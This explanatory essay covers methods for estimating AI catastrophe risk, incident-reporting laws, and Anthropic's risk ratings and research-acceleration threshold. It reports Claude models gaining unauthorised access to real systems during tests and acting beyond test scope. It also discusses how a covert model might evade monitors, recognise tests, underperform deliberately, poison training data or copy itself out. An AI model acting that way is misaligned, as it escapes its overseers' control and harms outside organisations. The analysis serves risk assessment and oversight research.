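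Current laws require reports of serious events but few near misses. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026 (ComplexDiscovery), requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. They must also warn an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by theft of or tampering with its parameters. The only provision that resembles near-miss reporting covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

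Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki takeover. He would rather expand those laws than rely on voluntary disclosure. That seems right if the aim is to compare companies, because under a voluntary system each company decides what to reveal.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also focuses on serious events. Companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The deadlines run from when the company learns of the event, so weak monitoring delays them. A dormant wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly fit any of the code's categories.

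Reports under the European code go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Developers must describe each incident but do not have to report how much people used the model, so readers will not be able to calculate an incident rate from the summary.

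## Can the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened be estimated?

Incident counts can cover only harms that have occurred, and the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence about how likely one is.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so chatbots have been widely used for about four years without a catastrophe. Even if the yearly risk were a constant 20%, there would be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of four years without one. At 95% confidence, one can conclude only that the yearly risk is below about 53%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, by the 3/n rule with years in place of trials, and by then the AI systems in use would have little in common with today's.

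Extinction raises a further problem, because nobody would be left to record it. Everyone who looks back on history finds that humanity has survived so far, whether the risk was high or low. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observation selection effect leads people to underestimate how often such disasters happen. The main objection is that survival is still more likely when the risk is low, so it is still evidence of low risk. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, 50 marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being shot dead, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. The objection is persuasive, though for AI the dispute makes little difference so far. Someone who starts out thinking that yearly risks of 1% and 10% are equally likely should, after four years of survival, be 59%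 confident in the lower figure if survival counts as ordinary evidence, and 50% confident if it counts as no evidence.

### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when there had been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate the risk by counting them. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, instead estimated the chance of a catastrophe from the chances of smaller failures, using diagrams called fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and works forwards, branching each time a safety system could work or fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale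 use of both methods.

The same approach can be applied to AI. Suppose that a group planning a biological attack has to get useful help from an AI model (step A), build a working weapon (step B) and avoid being caught before using it (step C). Then:

P(attack) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If the three probabilities are 40%, 10% and 50%, the group has a 2% chance of succeeding. A safeguard that halves the first probability cuts this to 1%. The risk falls by half whatever the other two numbers are, as long as the safeguard doesn't change them. An analyst could therefore know the proportion by which a safeguard reduces the risk without knowing the overall risk.

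But the steps are rarely independent. Suppose half the groups are skilled and half are novices, and the skilled groups are better at both building weapons and avoiding the police.

| Invented example | Skilled groups | Novices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get help from the model | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Build a working weapon | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Avoid being caught | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Do all three | 6.08% | 0.08% | 3.08% |
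| Do all three after a safeguard stops every novice | 6.08% | 0% | 3.04% |

The average for each step is unchanged, but the overall chance rises from 2% to about 3%. This is because 95% of the groups that build a weapon are skilled, which raises the chance of avoiding capture at that point from 50% to 77%.

Dependence matters even more when we judge the safeguard. If the safeguard stops every novice but no skilled group, it halves the average for the first step, from 40% to 20%, but hardly changes the risk. An analyst who multiplied the averages would wrongly report that it had halved the risk. The result also depends on the mix of attackers. With 99 novices for every skilled group, the same safeguard would cut the average chance of success by 57%.

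A Bayesian network keeps track of this kind of dependence. Each uncertain quantity is a node in a diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. Every node has a table of probabilities for each combination of its causes. In the example, the group's skill would be a node with arrows to the later steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a January 2026 paper by the same lead authors (Jackson, Raman and colleagues), proposes using these networks for AI-enabled cyberattacks and illustrates the idea with phishing. It breaks down the general worry that AI makes phishing worse into variables that researchers can measure, then recombines these into a risk estimate. It considers how AI helps attackers write convincing messages and choose their targets, and how it helps defenders.

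Analysts can update such a network when new evidence arrives. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model gives attackers a large advantage. Testers then manage to carry out a simulated attack with it. They would have an 80% chance of managing this if the model gave a large advantage, and a 30% chance if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a large advantage becomes:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

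If the yearly chance of a serious attack is 5% with the advantage and 1% without it, the overall estimate rises from 1.8% to 2.6%.

The arithmetic is easy, but good inputs are hard to find. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities. Experts would have to supply many of these, and Jackson and colleagues note that getting well-calibrated figures from them is difficult. Data on past attacks also go out of date quickly. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with people still directing much of the work. Jackson and colleagues recount that by that November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of tactical operations on its own.

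Risk models can also leave out whole routes to disaster. The methods from nuclear engineering depend on analysts identifying most of the ways a system could fail, which is much harder for general-purpose AI in open-ended surroundings. The estimated total risk excludes any route that nobody thought of, so it is probably too low. In one adaptation of these methods, analysts try to miss fewer routes by working systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, instead of starting from well-known scenarios. The results are broad bands of risk, not single probabilities.

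The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term, and Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what would qualify. For now, risk models seem more useful for comparing the risk from one route to catastrophe with and without a safeguard than for estimating the total risk.

### Asking experts and forecasters

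Another approach is to ask people for estimates, which can account for routes to catastrophe that no model includes. Their answers vary widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term questions) debated the risks and tried to persuade each other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. More recently, an Anthropic safety researcher gave a much higher figure, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

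| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Published AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% (median) |
| An Anthropic safety researcher | AI kills all humans | Next 10 years | Over 10% |

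If we spread each estimate evenly over the years it covers, the last implies a yearly risk more than 200 times that of the first. The last estimate is also one person's opinion, and news outlets are more likely to report an alarming estimate than a mild one.

The wording of the question can matter too. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent, but it does suggest that many respondents had no settled estimate.

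Nobody can score these forecasts in the usual way, because extinction would leave no one to score them and survival would barely show which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6% probability of surviving to 2100, and the AI specialists gave it 97%.

Forecasters do have a record on shorter-term questions about AI. In their 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues also asked about AI progress over the next few years. Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated progress on several benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

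The superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the specialists did, which is some reason to give less weight to their 0.38%. Faster progress probably leaves less time to make systems safe, but it is only one of the things that determine the risk. A forecaster could be right about benchmarks and still be wrong about whether a very capable system would try to harm people, or whether anyone could stop it.

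A fall in the median estimate from one year to the next would also be poor evidence that safety work had succeeded, because it could come from slower AI progress or a change in who answered. Asking the same people to estimate the risk with and without a particular safety measure would be more informative, since their general optimism or pessimism would affect both answers. The difference would still only show what they believe the measure achieves.

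### Inferring large accidents from small ones

Nuclear regulators later found a way to check their risk models against experience without waiting for a meltdown. In precursor analysis, engineers take a small event that really happened, such as the failure of a backup generator, and use an event tree to estimate how likely it was to lead to serious damage. Adding up these probabilities gives:

expected number of serious accidents ≈ Σ P(serious accident given precursor i)

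Ten precursors that each had a 1% chance of becoming a serious accident count as 0.1 accidents, even if no serious accident happened. Dividing this total by the number of years that reactors were running gives an accident rate.

The results can differ greatly from those of a risk model. The 1975 study estimated about one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, looked at 169 precursors at American plants between 1969 and 1979, a period that included the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They estimated one case of severe core damage in 220 to 590 years of reactor operation. Severe core damage is a slightly broader category than a meltdown, but the gap is still large. The nuclear industry argued that Minarick and Kukielka's rate was much too high.

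AI developers have begun to collect the kind of events such an analysis would need. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found the fourth in runs the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe.

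The rate was very different when UK AISI tested the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5. The model acted beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the two investigations counted different kinds of event. In both cases the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, so neither rate can serve as an estimate for ordinary use.

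The main unknown is the probability that an incident like these would have turned into a catastrophe. If it was one in 10,000 for each of Anthropic's four incidents, they count as 0.0004 catastrophes in total. If it was one in 100, they count as 0.04. A nuclear engineer can narrow this range by checking which safety systems were still working. For an AI agent, the analyst would need to find out whether it stopped because a safeguard blocked it, because it lacked the ability to do more, or because it had finished its task. Anthropic's four incidents also all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Fixing one problem may have removed most of that risk, so they are weaker evidence about the future than four unrelated incidents would be.

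Analysts can also extrapolate from the sizes of past accidents, but the results are very sensitive to the data. Suppose that 100 AI accidents a year cause at least $1 million in damage and 10 cause at least $10 million. If the number keeps falling tenfold each time the damage rises tenfold, an accident causing at least $1 trillion in damage should happen about once in 10,000 years. If 20 accidents instead of 10 had caused at least $10 million, and the number kept falling fivefold, the estimate would be about once in 156 years.

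Both versions of the method assume that large disasters resemble small ones. This is reasonable for many accidents, but less so for a model that hides its intentions. thezvi argues that such a model would try some strategies only once they had a decent chance of working, possibly well after it became able to carry them out. The record might then lack small failed attempts. Anthropic also lists possible sudden changes in models' abilities and tendencies among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report.

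### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer makes an overall claim, splits it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A safety case can combine test results, risk models and expert judgement, so it can use evidence that cannot be reduced to a single number.

Anthropic had committed to making such a safety case for future models that reach a certain level of capability. In October 2025 it published a practice version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), which focused on the model Claude Opus 4. They called it a "risk report" instead of a safety case because they were describing the level of risk they thought existed, not arguing that Anthropic had met a level set in advance. A developer that can't show it has met such a level can't make a safety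 case, but it can still finish a risk report by reporting a higher risk.

Anthropic's August 2026 report used a similar argument for what it called "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The concern is that a model with access to a powerful organisation's systems could tamper with them in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The report considered eight routes to such harm, including poisoning the training data of future models and a model copying itself out of the company's control.

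It then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Some might be unknown but pervasive, meaning that it would appear across many situations, and some might be unknown and appear only in narrow circumstances that tests could miss. For each kind:

risk = P(it exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of that harm not prevented

Adding the three results gives the total for the eight routes. thezvi accepts that the equation is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. Anthropic mostly argues for each part in words. For example, it judges it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment.

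Much of the argument depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Finding no traces of a model planning or acting against its overseers is good evidence that nothing is wrong only if the model can't do so without leaving traces. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence for the first claim comes largely from tests of how well models can hide their reasoning or actions, and thezvi objects that a model with strong covert abilities might also recognise those tests.

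Dependence also affects the argument about monitoring. Anthropic argues that a model would usually have to try many times to cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic's monitors would probably catch at least one attempt. This is much less reassuring if all the attempts could escape notice for the same reason. That could happen because the monitoring doesn't cover some uses of agents, and a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict which ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitors had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt. A model would then have only about a 0.5% chance of making 50 attempts unnoticed. If there were also a 5% chance that the model made all its attempts where it wasn't monitored, the chance of 50 unnoticed attempts would rise to about 5.5%.

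### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for this risk to "low" as a precaution, because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low".

Anthropic's argument relies on the company noticing when something goes wrong, and thezvi points out that it didn't notice its models' unintended internet access until events at OpenAI prompted a large search. thezvi is inclined to rate the risk "medium". The argument also has an internal problem, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

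METR, which had also reviewed the 2025 pilot, wrote an outside review of this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers working on these terms can find gaps in the reasoning but can't independently check the evidence.

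Anthropic had used nearly the same label for ten months.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |

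In April Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the same label. In June the summary of its Mythos 5 system card gave the risk as "low", which Anthropic later corrected to "very low" to match the main text. Few readers could have spotted the mistake from the label alone, because Anthropic had not attached a probability to either term.

A verbal rating can miss a large reduction in risk. Suppose "very low" meant a chance of catastrophe below one in 10,000 and "low" meant a chance from one in 10,000 to one in 100. A safeguard that cut the chance from one in 200 to one in 2,000 would remove 90% of the risk without changing the rating. But a tiny increase from just below one in 10,000 to just above it would change the rating.

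The rating can rise even when the actual risk falls. Fixing a hidden weakness reduces the risk, but discovering it may make the developer less confident that it has found all the others, and so lead it to raise the rating.

The rating in Anthropic's report also covers only misalignment in the company's current models, including ways they could corrupt future ones. The safety researcher's estimate of over 10% covers all AI over the next decade, so someone could consistently believe both.

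Anthropic could make its ratings more informative by giving each label a probability range and re-rating older models whenever its methods change. If Opus 4.6 would also get a "low" under the August method, the change since February came from the method, not the newer models. If it would still get a "very low", the newer models are probably riskier, despite any safety work Anthropic did in between.

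## How can anyone tell that a dangerous capability threshold is near?

A risk rating describes the models a developer already has, while a capability threshold helps it plan ahead. The developer promises to have stronger protections ready by the time a model has a named ability. thezvi calls the original idea "if-then commitments", in which a developer agrees in advance to do Y if X happens. The promise is only useful if the developer can tell that X is close, because better security or monitoring may take months to build.

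The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D) became urgent in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed three dangers from automated research. It could shift the balance of power within and between countries, and models with dangerous goals could use the technology they develop to cause enormous harm. Automated research on AI could also speed up AI progress so much that a wide range of other risks would follow. As models approached the threshold, Anthropic hoped to substantially strengthen its security against attackers who might steal or alter a model and its methods for detecting dangerous goals.

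The current wording took effect in July 2026. Ajeya Cotra (2026) paraphrases it as two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the speedup, rather than extra computing power or some other input.

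### A survey of 16 staff

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research, and gave five kinds of evidence for this judgment.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | Solved about 21 on average |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of research tasks | Scored 0.613, just above the cut-off of 0.6 |
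| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady for the past year, with low confidence |

The first set of research tasks was close to saturation. On the second, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but it scored higher. Software problems test only part of a researcher's job, and Anthropic had little confidence in its estimate of the overall pace, so it relied heavily on the staff survey. Staff said the model couldn't manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low".

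METR reviewed this part of the report in May and concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It criticised the survey's framing, small sample and coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had found it hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

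The survey could establish little. If 15 randomly chosen employees all answer "no", we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 18% of all employees would answer "yes". That limits the share of employees who hold an opinion, not the chance that the opinion is right. The question asked whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a replacement. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have answered "no", so every respondent could have thought the chance was nearly 50%.

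METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the report's support for that conclusion inadequate, even after Anthropic proposed changes. Since the release of Opus 4.6, METR's own evaluations had indicated that the model couldn't automate research in any key field, and there were no public reports of it doing so. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

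The absence of public reports is decent evidence that a model already in use has not crossed the threshold. But it gives no advance warning, because such reports would appear only after the model had started automating research. For this reason, METR asked Anthropic to publish more leading indicators.

### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

By August the rating had risen to "low". Webull reported that Anthropic still thought its models had not met the threshold but was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two.

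According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the August report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is below the threshold of 2, although the difference has no practical importance.

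Anthropic's indicators also disagreed, so how large an advance looked depended on which one someone watched. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. On a general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, a seemingly routine gain that thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, scores fell from 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview to 50.3% for Mythos 5, then jumped to 62.8% for Model 2.

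On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published a broader investigation on the same day. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,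 in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

Readers can't check how METR reached these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Even people who saw that evidence were unsure what to make of it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

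Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

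Anthropic declared the threshold met before it thought any single model had reached it, which is what an early warning system should do. But outsiders who relied on its public reports had little notice. In February they read that its models were far from fully automating research, and in August that progress had not yet doubled. Anthropic made its declaration just three months later.

### Too vague or too precise

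These disagreements came partly from the wording of the threshold. In February, Anthropic's recommendations to the industry described AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. No test can show whether an acceleration is dramatic. A developer and a worried outsider could honestly disagree about whether a 50% speed-up qualifies.

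The cut-off of 0.6 on Anthropic's research tasks had the opposite fault. Anyone could check whether a model had passed it, but passing it didn't mean much. Opus 4.6 passed it, and Anthropic still concluded, probably correctly, that the model couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job.

Whether the pace of AI progress has doubled depends on several choices, including the unit of progress and the baseline. Anthropic has experimented with measuring progress by how much more computing power an old model would have needed to match a new one. Measuring it in points on a capability index could give a different rate. METR compared recent progress with a baseline period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already making research 10% faster during that period, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would be 1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09 relative to research without AI.

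The condition about causes can also be read in two ways. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60% of the increase. AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the old rate. The threshold has been met if AI only needs to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI must double the pace by itself.

AI researchers disagree about whether regulators should set "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if a model crosses them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was split on red lines. Almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. The sample is small and probably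 unrepresentative, since the interviewers had invited 182 people.

A sceptic might hesitate over one existing red line, quoted by Field and colleagues, which says that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". If an AI system writes most of the code for its successor and an engineer approves the project as a whole, it is unclear whether that counts as approval of each improvement. Developers can disclose how much of the code AI writes without settling this question. Disclosure may matter more over time, because 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research models for internal use.

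### Why a failed test is only temporary reassurance

Many threshold tests work by ruling an ability out. For example, a model that fails at simplified research tasks almost certainly can't do the full job, but passing them doesn't show that it can. Once models start passing, the test no longer shows whether they have the ability. This is when the answer matters most, and the developer needs a harder test to get it.

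METR had the same difficulty with models already available to the public. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

A model can also fail a test it is able to pass, because testers gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing time. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and nobody can be sure they have done it completely. Anthropic partly allowed for this in its survey by asking what Opus 4.6 could do after three months of improvements to its tools. Outside testers may be at a further disadvantage. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their own AIs as the public does. Models may also underperform deliberately, or behave differently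 because they recognise a test.

Outsiders who see only released models can also underestimate the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models to the data raised one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### How far away is the threshold?

Suppose that some indicator of research ability grows exponentially and that danger begins when it reaches a certain level. Then:

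time remaining = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / current level)

If, for example, an indicator doubles every 4 months and has to grow eightfold to reach the danger threshold, the threshold is three doublings, or 12 months, away. But nobody knows exactly where danger begins. If the true threshold is a quarter of the estimate, the indicator only has to double, which takes 4 months. If it is four times the estimate, the indicator has to grow 32-fold, which takes 20 months.

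Uncertainty about the doubling time widens the range further.

| Growth needed | Doubles every 3 months | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 8-fold | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 32-fold | 15 months | 20 months | 25 months |

A fourfold error in estimating the threshold shifts the predicted crossing date by two doublings, however far away the threshold is. With a doubling time of 4 months, that is 8 months in either direction. This error is tolerable when the threshold seems to be five years away, but when it seems to be 4 months away, the true date could be anywhere from 4 months ago to 12 months from now. So a developer may become less able to tell which side of the threshold it is on as it gets closer, even if its measurements don't get worse. This resembles Anthropic's position in 2026, when it went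 from confident denial to uncertainty and then to an announcement based on expected models.

Incomplete elicitation also makes the threshold look further away than it is. If better tools would double a model's score on the indicator, the threshold is 4 months closer than it appears from the tests.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, which is a poor assumption for a threshold about AI speeding up AI research. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, three doublings take 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 = 9.76 months instead of 12, so extrapolating the past rate would give a date that is too late. Compute shortages or harder research problems could lengthen the doubling time instead, but according to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration.

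### Changing the rules on the way

Developers can also change the threshold as they approach it. Anthropic (2026) lists four revisions of its safety policy between the February version and July 8. The last took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August report, in which Anthropic explained an updated threshold for automated AI research.

A developer may revise a threshold late to fix a flaw in it rather than to avoid the consequences. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking acceleration that comes before full automation. The July wording addresses that gap because it is about acceleration, and keeping a worse definition only because it was older would have been hard to justify. Anthropic later announced that it had met the new threshold.

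Still, a company that can rewrite its threshold at any time has made a weak promise. thezvi expects that if any leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He accepts that companies sometimes need to loosen a rule, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. But he wants them to need much stronger reasons, and to tolerate real drawbacks even when a rule has come to look foolish. A developer could make revisions easier to judge by reporting for a year whether its models cross the old threshold as well as the new one.

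Changes to what a threshold triggers may matter more than changes to its wording. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that November the organisers of a critical public statement cited the decision against the company. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of a system card, reports that the same version of Anthropic's policy also put less emphasis on whether a model had crossed a given line and more on regular assessments of overall risk.

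In its February risk report, Anthropic defended continuing development. It judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. The report distinguished the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already pose from the risk if every developer behaved like Anthropic. It presented the most ambitious protections as recommendations for the whole industry. If other companies would continue anyway, this reasoning counts against Anthropic pausing alone, because a lone pause would give up the benefits without removing most of the risk. The reasoning is consistent with chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September for the whole AI industry to slow down.

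The argument has some force, but it could justify continuing at almost any level of danger as long as competitors were equally dangerous. The company making the judgement also profits from continuing. On the other hand, companies may be more honest about whether they have crossed a threshold if the consequences are milder. A company that had to stop work after crossing one would have a strong reason to find that it hadn't. Anthropic might have been slower to announce in November that it had met the threshold if doing so had required it to stop.

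### Measuring the length of tasks

Testers can reduce the problem of saturation by measuring the length of tasks that a model can complete. METR gives models tasks of many lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs. It then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. In principle this measure has no maximum, so testers can keep comparing new models with old ones by adding longer tasks.

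The result depends heavily on the success rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimate was about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 1 hour and 10 minutes at 80%. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues described a path towards AI systems that could handle research projects of 40 hours or more. If the threshold is 40 hours and time horizons double every 4 months, a model would reach it about 7 months after February 2026 at the 50% rate and about 20 months after at the 80% rate. Which rate matters depends on how disruptive failures are. A research team can use an agent that fails half the time if its mistakes are easy to spot, but not if each one takes days to find.

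Longer tasks also take a lot of expert time to calibrate. If three experts each completed 100 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 12,000 hours in total, or about six years of full-time work for one person. The length of task that models can complete could double several times before the new tasks were ready. Testers could instead ask experts to estimate how long each task would take, but that would bring back some of the guesswork that timing was supposed to remove.

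Task length measures performance on well-specified tasks, but Anthropic's staff said in February that the model struggled with ambiguous ones and lacked judgement about priorities. A model with a very long time horizon might therefore still be unable to run a research programme. But if people choose the research questions and AI does most of the remaining work, progress could double long before any model could replace a senior researcher.

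### Measuring the automation of research

Developers can also look at how research is changing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for this. Some measure how much of the work AI does, and others measure the effects. The paper recommends combining several metrics because no single one tracks automation perfectly.

| Metric | What an increase could mean | Another possible explanation |
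|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of research spending | AI is replacing human researchers | Computer chips became more expensive |
| Researchers' time spent checking AI's work | AI is doing more of the research itself | A new project needs more careful checks |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | People are handing over more control | Staff record their use of AI more fully |
| Attempts by AI to subvert oversight | Models are behaving worse | Monitoring has improved |
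| Defects found in AI-written work | Review is failing to catch mistakes | Reviewers are searching harder |

Two of these metrics together can be more informative than either alone. Chan and colleagues would be particularly concerned if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in its work. Companies might be finding more defects because they search more thoroughly, but that wouldn't make the combination safe.

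They also define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. If agents triple the amount of code they write while staff have the same number of hours to review it, the gap will probably widen even if the agents are no more capable than before. A test of the model alone would miss this. AI tools that help people review code could narrow the gap, so more automation doesn't always mean less control.

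They also propose comparing how much AI speeds up safety research with how much it speeds up capabilities research. Doubling the speed of both would probably be less dangerous than doubling the speed of capabilities research alone. But safety research may be harder to speed up, because safety is harder to measure and models may hide misbehaviour. Even if both doubled in speed, governments and other institutions might respond no faster than before.

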